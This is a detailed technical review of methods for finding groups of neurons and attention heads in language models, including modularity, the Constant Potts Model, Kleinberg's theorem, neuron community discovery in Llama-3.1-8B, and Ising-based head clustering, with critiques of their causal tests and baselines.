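**Density.** A ring of 1,000 units, each with edges to the five units on either side, can have a high Q without having natural boundaries. By Guimerà and colleagues' formula, its best division has a Q of about 0.89, with about 18 groups of 55 units. A random graph with the same average degree reaches only about 0.32 by their approximation. But every unit in the ring has identical surroundings, so moving all the boundaries along by 20 units would give the same Q. The units have an order, but the boundaries between groups are arbitrary. Something similar could happen with the "spacing fin", the group of tokens that the susceptibility plots arranged by the number of preceding spaces, which an algorithm could cut at five spaces or at eight.

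To test whether clusters are stable, a researcher can split the prompts into two halves, cluster separately on each half and compare the groups. Noise differs between the halves, so groups that come from noise should not match. If the two samples shared many prompts, they would also share some of the noise, which would make the clusters look more stable than they are.

Gradients are harder, and the result depends on how agreement is measured. Suppose clustering on one half of the prompts divides a ring of 100 units into ten groups of ten, and clustering on the other half gives the same division shifted by five units. The two divisions agree on about 90% of all pairs, mainly because most pairs are in different groups both times. Of the pairs that shared a group in the first division, only 44% still do in the second. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that a boundary is natural. An algorithm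 that has to divide evenly spaced points on a line into two groups will cut near the middle every time, although the line has no gap there.

Under the Constant Potts Model, the cliques in the ring persist as separate, intact groups for every γ between 0.04 and 1. In a simple ring, where each unit has edges only to its two neighbours, the best group size is about √(2/γ), so it falls from 20 units at γ = 0.005 to 10 at 0.02 and 5 at 0.08. No size persists, which indicates a gradient. Chance clumps in a sparse random graph can persist too, so the same sweep has to be run on null data. A real group can exist in only a narrow range of γ. A strict persistence rule would discard such a group, but Shilov and colleagues' pooling would keep it.

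If a community is a separable part of the model, ablating it should damage some predictions and leave most others alone, compared with ablating a matched control. Groups that reflect only noise should fail this test. To check whether a boundary merely divides a gradient, one can compare the interaction terms between neighbours on opposite sides of it with those between equally similar neighbours on the same side. If the terms are just as large across the boundary, the algorithm probably imposed it.

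This test can miss two real groups that back each other up, because each may seem unimportant when ablated alone. A unit that matters on every prompt can also make any group that contains it seem necessary, so researchers should ablate such units alone before testing groups. Q partly corrects for these units because its null model spreads the edges of highly connected nodes across the whole graph. The Constant Potts Model has no such correction, so the edge weights have to supply it, as the z-scores do in the Llama graph.

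Compression can help distinguish natural clusters from imposed ones. Suppose a study records 100,000 numbers, the effects of 100 units on each of 1,000 prompts. If the units form ten tight groups, the groups' average profiles and a list of their members reproduce the table almost exactly with about a tenth of the numbers. If the profiles are unrelated noise and are grouped at random in tens, the averages take up just as many numbers but explain only about a tenth of the variation, so the grouping gains nothing.

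An advantage of compression is that it can compare clusters with other kinds of structure. If effects vary along a gradient, a description that gives each unit's position and a rule for how effects change with position would be shorter than one with ten separate profiles. Researchers who consider only clusters would miss this. The result also depends on how precisely the description must reproduce each number, which researchers also have to choose. Compression seems the best of the five for judging a whole map, but only interventions can show that the map's groups work separately.

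### Units that belong to several groups

Most clustering methods put each unit in exactly one group. Shilov and colleagues note that a neuron may take part in several mechanisms, so this rule can separate neurons that work together. They get some overlap by pooling groups from several resolutions, but the clustering at each resolution still puts each neuron in only one group.

For example, a graph of two triangles that share a corner has five nodes and six edges, and the shared node has degree 4. Grouping the shared node with the left-hand pair gives a modularity of Q = (3/6 − (8/12)²) + (1/6 − (4/12)²) = 0.11. Grouping it with the right-hand pair gives the same score, so the algorithm's answer may depend on its random seed. A researcher could not tell from a single run that the shared node belongs equally to both groups.

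Lange and colleagues' formula for Q permits soft membership, in which a unit can belong partly to several groups. Giving half of the shared node to each triangle raises Q to 0.17, higher than either hard division. However, each unit's shares have to add up to 1, so a neuron that is essential to two mechanisms would look like half a member of each, the same as a neuron that contributes weakly to both. Another approach is to cluster the edges instead of the nodes, so one unit can have edges in several groups.

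Overlapping groups can fit noise even more easily than separate ones because each unit can belong to more than one group. The evidence that a unit is shared is stronger if ablating it damages the predictions associated with both groups, while ablating the rest of either group damages only the predictions associated with that group.

### Do trained networks have clusters?

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) compared trained image classifiers with null models made from the same weights. The study is old by the standards of AI research and concerns connection weights rather than the effects of ablation, but its design is still instructive. They treated neurons as nodes and the absolute size of each weight as an edge weight, then divided each network into 12 groups. They measured the n-cut, which is the share of each group's connection weight that leaves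 the group, summed over the groups. A lower n-cut means clearer groups. The two joined triangles have an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29.

They built the null by shuffling the weights within each layer 50 times and clustering every shuffled network. This keeps each layer's set of weights but destroys their arrangement. The main networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Some were also pruned, which removed 90% of the weights during extra training. The table gives averages over five networks trained on handwritten digits. L1 is a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and L2 is a penalty on their squares.

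| Training | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| Pruning only | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Pruning and L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut, but much of the drop also appeared in the shuffled networks, so that part came from having fewer connections. The gap between real and shuffled networks is a better guide. Pruning widened it from 0.14 to 0.30 without dropout and from 0.33 to 0.90 with dropout. The comparison also matters for the unpruned L1 networks, whose n-cut of 9.06 is lower than that of the plain networks but much higher than that of their own shuffled versions.

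Even the best networks in the table were far from cleanly divided. An n-cut of 8.35 over 12 groups means that about 70% of an average group's connection weight leaves the group, compared with 77% after shuffling. The earlier version of the paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes such networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Having a lower n-cut than a shuffled network is a much weaker condition than Simon's near decomposability, which requires weak links between a system's parts.

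The result also varied with the type of network. Pruning did not make small convolutional networks more clusterable than their shuffles. A larger one trained on colour photographs was reliably more clusterable than its shuffles only with both pruning and dropout. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, but some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, while its shuffles averaged 4.185 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so the gap was 60 standard deviations but only 1.4% of the n-cut.

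The number of groups also mattered. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, at least 70% of the pruned networks beat all 320 of their shuffles, but with two groups, none of the 40 networks did.

Filan and colleagues also found that networks that could not learn a large set of random images with random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. When the set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Clusters can therefore form in a network that has learned nothing general, so finding them does not show that the network has divided a task into meaningful parts. Separable tasks may still encourage clusters, because the gap in clusterability between networks and their shuffled versions was wider after training to sum pairs of unrelated digits than after training on pairs of the same digit.

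Dropout's effect fits a later result from Lange and colleagues, who found that dropout raised the modularity score Q and attributed the increase to units that were near-copies of each other. Such redundancy might also explain some of the weight clusters, though Filan and colleagues did not test this. Shilov and colleagues make a more direct comparison in Llama by shuffling neurons between communities and running the same ablation tests on the shuffled groups.

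### Is there a correct clustering?

Network scientists often judge a clustering algorithm by whether it recovers known labels, such as the school classes in a friendship network. Peel, Larremore and Clauset argued in 2017 that such labels are only further facts about the nodes, not a ground truth, and may have little to do with why the links formed. They also proved that different true divisions can produce the same network, so we cannot always tell from the links alone which division produced it. By the same argument, a map of neurons is not wrong just because its groups fail to match categories such as grammar and arithmetic.

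Jon Kleinberg had proved a more general result in 2002. He considered three properties that a clustering method might be expected to have:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
- Richness: every possible division is the answer for some set of distances.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between groups leaves the groups unchanged.

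No method has all three. Suppose one did. By richness, it puts every point in its own group for some set of distances D, and puts all the points together for another set E. We can multiply E by a constant large enough that each of its distances is larger than the matching distance in D. By scale invariance, the points still form one group. But the enlarged E is also D with every distance between groups stretched, so by consistency every point should still be alone, which is a contradiction.

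If edge weights replace distances, Q is scale-invariant but not consistent. Doubling every weight leaves Q unchanged, but strengthening the edges inside a third, unconnected group can merge the two triangles. The Constant Potts Model is not scale-invariant, because doubling the weights while γ stays the same can change the groups.

One reply to Kleinberg is that consistency is too strong a requirement. If half of a group's members move much closer to each other while the other half stay where they are, a sensible method might well report two groups. Another reply is that researchers can give up scale invariance and choose a resolution suited to their purpose. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that the data do not determine which method to use.

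This matters less for a transformer than for a friendship network, because researchers can run new interventions. If they want a map that predicts the effect of ablating several units together, they can build rival maps from some ablations and test which best predicts the results of the rest. They should choose the purpose and the score before looking at the clusters. Different purposes may still lead to different maps. In the earlier example with four units, the best pairs for predicting when each unit is active were different from the best pairs for predicting which output it changes. But pairing A with D and B with C would be worse for both purposes.

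## Neuron groups found from shared influence on predictions

Neuron community discovery applies these ideas to Llama-3.1-8B. Shilov and colleagues, from the AI company Goodfire and Imperial College London, published the method in November 2026. They found thousands of neuron groups that pass causal tests. For about 10% of new prompts, at least one group can replace part of the model's computation, compared with about 3% for randomly reassembled groups. Most of the result therefore depends on which neurons the method groups together.

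### From ten million prompts to candidate groups

Half of the main set of prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text. For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues looked only at the final token, where the model predicts what comes next. They ranked the neurons in each layer by the gradient estimate of their influence and kept the top five. They left out the last two of Llama's 32 layers because influence there seemed to be spread over more neurons. The remaining 30 layers gave 150 neurons per prompt.

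A drawback of taking five neurons from every layer is that a layer that hardly matters for a prompt still supplies five. It probably also helps include neurons that back each other up. These may all have small estimated effects, but each one only has to outrank the other neurons in its own layer.

The graph connects two neurons if they appear together on at least five prompts and the z-score is at least 8. An average neuron makes the top five on about 3,500 of the ten million prompts, so two unrelated neurons would appear together on about 1.2 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Eleven joint appearances are therefore enough to connect them. There are about 92 billion possible pairs, so even if all neurons were unrelated and equally likely to make the top five, several thousand pairs would meet the cut-off by chance.

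The clustering step should filter out most of these stray edges. The edge weights are z-scores, so the resolution γ of the Constant Potts Model works as a minimum average z-score across all pairs in a group, with missing edges counted as zero. The six values of γ were 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. An isolated pair with a z-score of 9 would not form a group at any of these values. Two neurons that each appear on 10,000 prompts and appear together on 5,000 have a z-score of about 1,580, which is high enough to pair them at all six.

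After removing the "always on" neurons, Shilov and colleagues discarded any group with more than 128 members.

### The three causal tests

Each test zeroes neurons in a set of layers at the final token and measures the KL divergence from the original prediction. Shilov and colleagues tested a community only on prompts where at least one of its neurons ranked in the top five for its layer.

| Test | What the test zeroes in the layers S | Passes when |
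|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community's neurons | D(p ‖ p without C) ≥ 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the "always on" ones | D(p ‖ p without S) ≥ 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community and the "always on" ones | D(p ‖ p with only C in S) ≤ 0.2 |

The sufficiency test is informative only if the layer is necessary for the prediction. If zeroing a whole layer gave a divergence of only 0.05, then keeping any group, even an empty one, would preserve the prediction. Both layer-wide tests leave the "always on" neurons active because many predictions depend on them, so zeroing them could make a layer look necessary for reasons unrelated to the community.

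A community "explains" a prompt if it passes all three tests on the same set S. This explanation is partial because every attention head and every MLP outside S works normally during the tests, as do the MLPs in S at earlier tokens. If S is a single layer, the other 31 MLPs are untouched, so a pass means only that a few neurons can replace one layer's MLP at the final token.

The tests also set neurons to zero rather than to their mean activations, so a group could pass the necessity test only because later layers rely on its constant output.

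### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The clearest example is a community that promotes words beginning with a vowel sound after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", Llama predicts "essential" with probability 0.75. Without the community, its top prediction is "crucial", with probability 0.33. The full community passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in the article "an".

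That figure does not show how many "an" prompts the community handles, so Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 of them without first checking whether the community mattered to them. They tested six of its neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Together, these layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, four of which are "always on".

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the top token's probability |
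|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all but the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The model originally gave its top token an average probability of 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is large. The exceptions were mostly set phrases such as "to give you an example", where removing the six neurons made little difference.

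Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. This may be because some of the other neurons promote words that would not fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

Removing six randomly chosen neurons left most predictions almost unchanged, but this is a weak control because most neurons have little effect on any given prompt. A stronger control would remove neurons that are influential on other prompts. The 99.7% figure also does not establish that the community's effect is specific, because it counts only prompts where the community passed all three tests. Removing the community could damage other predictions that it is not sufficient to produce.

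### Which members can replace each other

To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the community had passed the tests. They zeroed every other neuron in the six layers except the "always on" ones, then tried all 64 subsets of the six. The table identifies each neuron by its layer.

| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
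| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 14 alone | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Keeping only the layer-14 neuron recovers about 86% of the difference between keeping none of the six neurons and keeping all six. But removing it from the full group changes almost nothing because the other five compensate, which is the backup pattern.

Removing neuron 5 or neuron 14 alone raises the KL divergence by at most about 0.01, but removing both raises it by 0.59. Independent effects can look like an interaction when measured by KL divergence, but two effects this small could not produce an increase of 0.59 without interacting.

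Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" and suggest that some communities may repeatedly reinforce one or two directions in the residual stream. If so, the six neurons may each perform a version of the same simple step. The group would still be useful in a map for predicting the effects of ablation, but it would be a weaker example of an internal mechanism.

Another community, made up of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, copies names from earlier in the text. In a prompt about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model correctly repeats "Delta" with near certainty. With the community removed, it predicts "location" instead.

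In the same kind of subset test, removing only neuron 6134 in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, and the other six neurons could not compensate. Attention heads are known to help with copying, but Shilov and colleagues did not test whether this community works with them.

Both communities passed the same tests, so we can't tell from a pass whether a group's neurons back each other up or the group depends on one crucial neuron.

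### How many prompts the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues measured coverage, the share of prompts that at least one community explains, on about 8.9 million new prompts from the same sources, after removing duplicates. In the rows with a layer requirement, a prompt counts as covered only if a single community passes the test on one set of at least that many layers.

| Largest community allowed | Layers explained together | Coverage |
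|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

Pooling resolutions raised coverage from 5.7% of prompts, with the best single value of γ (256), to 10.3% with all six values. Shilov and colleagues chose the six from 14 values because they gave the highest coverage on the evaluation prompts, which could have inflated the result. However, choosing on the discovery prompts alone gave the same six, and all 14 together covered only 10.4%.

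A few communities account for much of the coverage. At γ = 256, ten of them covered about 1.5% of all prompts, more than a quarter of the prompts covered at that resolution.

Most of the explained predictions seem fairly routine. A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities at γ = 256 into broad types, though its labels may be unreliable. Communities for common phrases, such as "each other", made up 42.3% of the communities and covered 31.3% of the explained prompts. Those for grammar made up only 2.9% of the communities but covered 15.3% of the prompts. Those for retrieval and computation, which includes copying and arithmetic, covered 2.9% of the prompts.

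### Why the shuffled baseline matters

Each community has many chances to pass because the search tries every unbroken run of layers in its list. That gives 21 sets for a community spread over six layers and 120 for one spread over 15. If each set had an independent 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one pass would be 19% with 21 sets and 70% with 120. The sets overlap, so the actual increase is smaller. But a prompt counts as explained if any one of thousands of communities passes, which further raises the chance of a lucky pass.

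Shilov and colleagues therefore ran the same search on shuffled communities. Within each layer, they randomly swapped neurons between communities that had explained at least one prompt. Each community kept its size and layers, and each neuron belonged to as many communities as before. In a separate experiment on 852,263 prompts, the real communities covered 9.94% of the prompts and the shuffled ones covered 2.91%.

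This control is demanding because the shuffled groups contain the same influential neurons. If a single neuron can explain a layer's contribution by itself, its group can still pass after the shuffle. Some of the 2.91% may therefore reflect real effects of individual neurons. The remaining seven percentage points are better evidence for the groups themselves.

Shilov and colleagues report this baseline only for explaining at least one layer. Random groups would probably explain four or twelve layers at once much less often than one, so the 8.7% and 3.3% figures may be stronger evidence than the 10.3%, but we can't be sure without shuffled results for those cases.

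### Activation is a poor guide to influence

The same experiment compared ways of choosing the top five neurons in each layer. All the groups faced the same causal tests.

| How the study ranked neurons | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
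| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| *Shuffled communities* | *2.91%* |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

Groups found from activation alone did no better than random groups of influential neurons. This result is consistent with Lange and colleagues' finding that upstream and downstream groups mostly don't match, and extends it to a transformer.

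The comparison somewhat favours gradients because the tests measure effects on the prediction, and gradient scores select neurons for those effects. The shuffle also used neurons from the gradient-based communities, so it doesn't show whether activation-based groups would beat their own shuffled versions.

### What the search can miss

A behaviour may depend on a small group of neurons even if the method finds no community for it. The prompts may contain too few examples of the behaviour, the gradient estimate may miss the relevant neurons, or the clustering may separate them. Shilov and colleagues found that the results were sensitive to both the data and the resolution, so small groups could explain more than 10.3%.

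A more basic limitation is that the method looks only at the final token. For "2+5=", some neurons might process the digits at earlier positions and others might add them at the final one. The method could find the neurons that do the addition but not their connection to the neurons that process the digits.

No one seems to have independently replicated the community results or published a critique of them yet. The most informative replication would use a different model, include shuffled baselines for several layers at once, and compare zero ablation with mean ablation.

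### Modules from co-activation alone

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead use only activations. They simultaneously divide all of a model's neurons into K modules and the input texts into K matching groups. Each neuron belongs to exactly one module, and each text to exactly one group.

Write A(i, j) for the average size of neuron i's activation on text j, after putting all neurons on a common scale. If module k has the neurons U_k and the texts S_k, the method maximises ξ × B, where

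ξ = the average of A(i, j) over all neuron–text pairs that share a module

B = K / Σ 1 / ( |U_k| · |S_k| )

The first factor increases with activation inside modules, and the second increases as the modules become closer in size. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering, moves each neuron to whichever module gives the highest score, does the same for each text, and repeats until no neuron or text moves.

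The second factor can outweigh the first. Suppose we divide four neurons and four texts into two modules. If each module has two neurons and two texts, B is 2 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 4. If one module has three of each and the other has one of each, B is 2 / (1/9 + 1) = 1.8. The unequal division scores higher only if its average activation is more than 2.2 times as high. A model with a few large modules and many small ones would therefore tend to look more evenly divided than it is.

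Yu and colleagues tested the method on three Qwen2.5 models, with 5 to 20 modules. They measured success by the objective itself and by how accurately a simple classifier could predict a text's category, such as mathematics or translation, from the average activation of each module. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules, using logistic regression as the classifier.

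| Method | Objective (millions) | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' algorithm | 25.2 | 75.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 16.9 | 64.9% |
| K-means | 13.1 | 70.7% |
| Mini-batch K-means | 12.5 | 73.4% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 9.8 | 73.0% |
| Spectral clustering | 1.3 | 61.4% |

We would expect Yu and colleagues' algorithm to score highest on the objective, since none of the other methods is designed to maximise it. Its lead in accuracy is only two percentage points. Spectral co-clustering has the second-best objective but the second-worst accuracy, so a higher objective doesn't reliably indicate more informative modules, even by the researchers' own standard.

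Neither measure shows that the model uses these modules. A classifier can recognise mathematical text from neurons that respond to digits, even if those neurons contribute nothing to the answer. Yu and colleagues also present a heatmap in which each module is most active on the texts assigned to it, but the algorithm chooses neurons and texts to produce that pattern, so shuffled data would show a weaker version of it.

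"Decoupled" here means that modules share no neurons and respond to different texts, which is a much weaker claim than that they work independently. Testing for independence would require ablating each module and comparing the effects with those of ablating random groups of the same size from the same layers. The modules are also far larger than Shilov and colleagues' communities. With ten modules, the average module contains a tenth of the model's neurons, so ablating it might break the model on every text.

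### Are neurons good units for a map?

Both methods assume that a neuron is a sensible unit. The small neuron sets that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement support this assumption. Their result also held when the selection method could not compare each sentence with a matching one that had the opposite answer. This matters for an unlabelled search because nobody can write matching sentences for an unknown behaviour.

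Arora and colleagues also grouped neurons by their descriptions. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 influential neurons in Llama, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of five groups changed the model's top prediction, but rescaling the "state" group did not. The descriptions were a good but imperfect guide to function, and Arora and colleagues call for principled ways to cluster neurons.

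Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest, which makes these neurons easier to place in a single group.

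A later check in a forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), suggests that the 92.2% figure makes predictions look sparser than they are. The experiment did not touch one expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

The post also measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These figures are hard to compare directly with communities of at most 128 neurons, because they cover the whole MLP computation for a token and the communities replace only parts of it. Still, they suggest that a few small communities probably won't account for a complete prediction.

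Researchers also disagree about how many neurons have a single role. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that much of what looks like a neuron mixing unrelated concepts is really the neuron extending one pattern to related cases. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. An unlabelled map can avoid some of this dispute, because nobody has to decide whether two uses of a neuron share a meaning.

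Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still play different roles in different contexts. One Llama neuron promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Because its effect is the same in both cases, a map based on outputs would group the two uses together, while one based on inputs might separate them.

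Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A search limited to small groups may therefore be poorly suited to studying factual recall, even if each neuron involved is easy to understand.

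## Attention-head groups: from co-activation to ablation

Yu and colleagues grouped neurons that are active on the same texts but did not ablate the groups. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped attention heads whose attention becomes concentrated on the same inputs, then ablated a chosen group by zeroing its heads and compared the damage with that from zeroing random sets of heads. Groups from two ordinary models passed this test, which Xu calls closure, and a group from a mixture-of-experts model failed it. How firm these results are depends a good deal on how one measures the damage.

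The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, while OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE have 256 each. OLMoE's router sends each token to 8 of the 64 experts in a layer.

Xu used two batches of 2,000 sequences per model. In the synthetic batch, each sequence contains a pair A B among random tokens and ends with a second A, so the correct next token is B. For the natural-text batch, Xu kept only positions where the next token had already appeared in the passage, as described in the earlier paper *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026). Both batches therefore favour copying, and the natural-text batch is not an ordinary sample of text.

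### From attention weights to communities

For each head and sequence, Xu recorded the largest attention weight at the position where the model makes its prediction. A head that gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.7, whichever token receives the 0.7. This score can be computed without guessing in advance what the head attends to.

However, a high score can mean that a head is nearly idle, so two heads that are nearly idle on the same inputs would count as co-active. Many heads put most of their attention weight on the first token of the text, where the value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that this weight scales the head's output, since a head with 0.9 of its weight on the first token has only 0.1 left for tokens that contribute to the output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ablating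 such heads one at a time had little effect. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) puts 80.9% of the heads in the finished OLMo and 75.8% of those in OLMoE in the first-token class.

Next, Xu replaced each score with +1 if it was above that head's own median and −1 otherwise. Each head then scores +1 on half of the sequences, so heads that are always focused do not seem related to every other head. The drawback is that tiny variations in one head, such as its largest weight moving between 0.97 and 0.99, count as much as large variations in another.

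The third step fits an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. It gives a pattern of states s the probability

P(s) ∝ exp( Σ h_i s_i + Σ J_ij s_i s_j )

where h_i is head i's own tendency towards +1, J_ij is the coupling between heads i and j, and the second sum counts each pair once. A coupling measures how two heads are related when all the others stay fixed. If head A drives both B and C, then B and C will correlate, but their coupling can be close to zero.

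The model implies that

ln [ P(s_i = +1) / P(s_i = −1) ] = 2h_i + 2 Σ J_ij s_j

given the states of the other heads, so an ordinary logistic regression for each head can estimate its couplings. Xu then averaged the two estimates for each pair. In the tightest community the average coupling was 0.336, so switching one head from −1 to +1 multiplies the odds of +1 for another by e^(4 × 0.336), or 3.8. For an average coupling to heads outside the community, 0.058, the factor is only 1.3. With 256 heads there are 32,640 couplings to estimate from 2,000 sequences, so many of the weak ones must be mostly noise.

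Bhalla, Fel and colleagues had used this recipe on sparse autoencoder features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), but it may not be the best one for heads. Mutual information is a simpler measure of how well one head's state predicts another's. In the two dense models (those without experts), it gave clusters that matched known head types about twice as well as the recipe's clusters did, though Xu did not ablate them.

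Spectral clustering then groups the heads, using the absolute value of each coupling as the edge weight. It computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph and uses them as coordinates, so that strongly connected heads lie close together. K-means then divides the points into k groups, where k is chosen using labels.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* had labelled heads by what they attend to, such as the first token, the previous token or the current one. A head gets a label if it attends to that target at least 30 times as strongly as to an average other position. Xu tried five values of k from 4 to 12 and kept the one whose clusters best matched these labels by the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. To choose one community for ablation, Xu used the score

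purity × isolation × size factor

Purity is the share of the community's labelled heads that have its most common label. Isolation is the average coupling inside the community divided by the average coupling to heads outside it. The size factor favours larger communities up to a limit.

### The five tests

Xu zeroed the community's heads and measured three things at the prediction position: the loss, the accuracy of the model's top choice, and the logit of the correct token. Five random sets with the same number of heads served as controls. For each measure,

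z = (change for the community − average change for the controls) / standard deviation of the controls' changes

A community passes if the loss rises, accuracy and the target logit fall, and the damage is clearly greater than in the controls. The table gives each change with its z-score in brackets. The OLMoE row covers only the prompts on which Xu found the community.

| Model and text | Heads | Loss | Accuracy, points | Target logit | Xu's verdict |
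|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 (1.8) | −0.75 (−2.0) | −1.57 (−2.7) | Pass |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 (2.1) | — (−1.2) | −0.64 (−2.1) | Weak pass |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 (36.4) | −17.4 (−50.6) | −4.88 (−50.9) | Pass |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 (2.0) | −6.8 (−9.9) | −3.00 (−52.5) | Pass |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 (−5.6) | −1.7 (−0.2) | −1.52 (−3.0) | Fail |

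The synthetic results are weak evidence because it is hard to find the heads behind an ability that a model barely shows. OLMo got 20 of the 2,000 synthetic prompts right (1%) before ablation and 5 afterwards. Its loss was 9.47, worse than the 9.20 (ln 9,900) it would have got by guessing uniformly among the 9,900 tokens from which the batch was drawn. Pythia's loss was worse still, at 9.92.

Xu also notes that removing OLMo's five heads, all in layer 0, did slightly more damage than removing all 16 heads in that layer (+1.85 against +1.78), and infers that the other 11 contribute almost nothing or duplicate the five. But removing random sets of five from those 11, as a control, raised the loss by 0.60 on average. Xu labels all five heads in the community as attending to the current token, not as induction heads, which do the copying. The community may supply something that induction heads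 need, or something that nearly every prediction needs.

### A z-score of 36

The ten OLMo heads have the largest z-score on loss, but their effect is smaller than that of the five heads in the synthetic test. Ablating the ten heads raised the loss by 1.44, while ablating the controls lowered it by 0.12 on average, a gap of 1.56. The z-score is about 36 because the controls' standard deviation was only 0.043. With the synthetic test's standard deviation of 0.69, the same gap would give a z-score of 2.3.

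A standard deviation estimated from five values can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The choice of controls probably matters more. The community lies entirely in layers 0 and 1, and Xu mentions drawing controls from the same layers only for the synthetic tests. If the natural-text controls came from the whole model, a typical set of ten contained about one head from the first two layers, so the controls were not matched to the community by layer.

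Ablating early heads does unusual damage in OLMo. In a companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ablated heads while the models continued sequences such as days of the week. Ablating five chosen heads in OLMo lowered accuracy by 81 points, but ablating random sets from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 18. Controls from layers 0 and 1 would therefore probably have done greater and more varied damage on natural text than the controls Xu used. The fall in accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4% is still large, but it is unclear how much of it is specific to this community.

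### Why the target logit and the loss disagree

For Pythia on natural text, the z-score was 52.5 on the target logit and 2.0 on the loss. Xu takes this as a sign of redundancy, with later layers partly rebuilding what the nine heads supplied. The definition of the loss suggests a simpler explanation:

loss = ln Σ exp(logit of each token) − logit of the correct token

The loss is the log-sum-exp of all the logits minus the correct token's logit, so a shift shared by every logit cancels out. In Pythia the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05, so the log-sum-exp must have fallen by 2.95. Nearly all of the drop was shared with competing tokens. Xu writes that the correct token's log-probability fell by 3.00, but log-probability is the negative of the loss, so on average it fell by 0.05.

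Ablating the community still lowered accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1%, but the score of 52.5 mostly reflects a shift that doesn't change the predictions. The same is true of part of the OLMo result, where about 3.4 logits of the 4.9-logit change were shared. Xu recommends the target logit as the primary measure, followed by accuracy and then loss. The gap between the correct logit and a competitor's would be a better primary measure.

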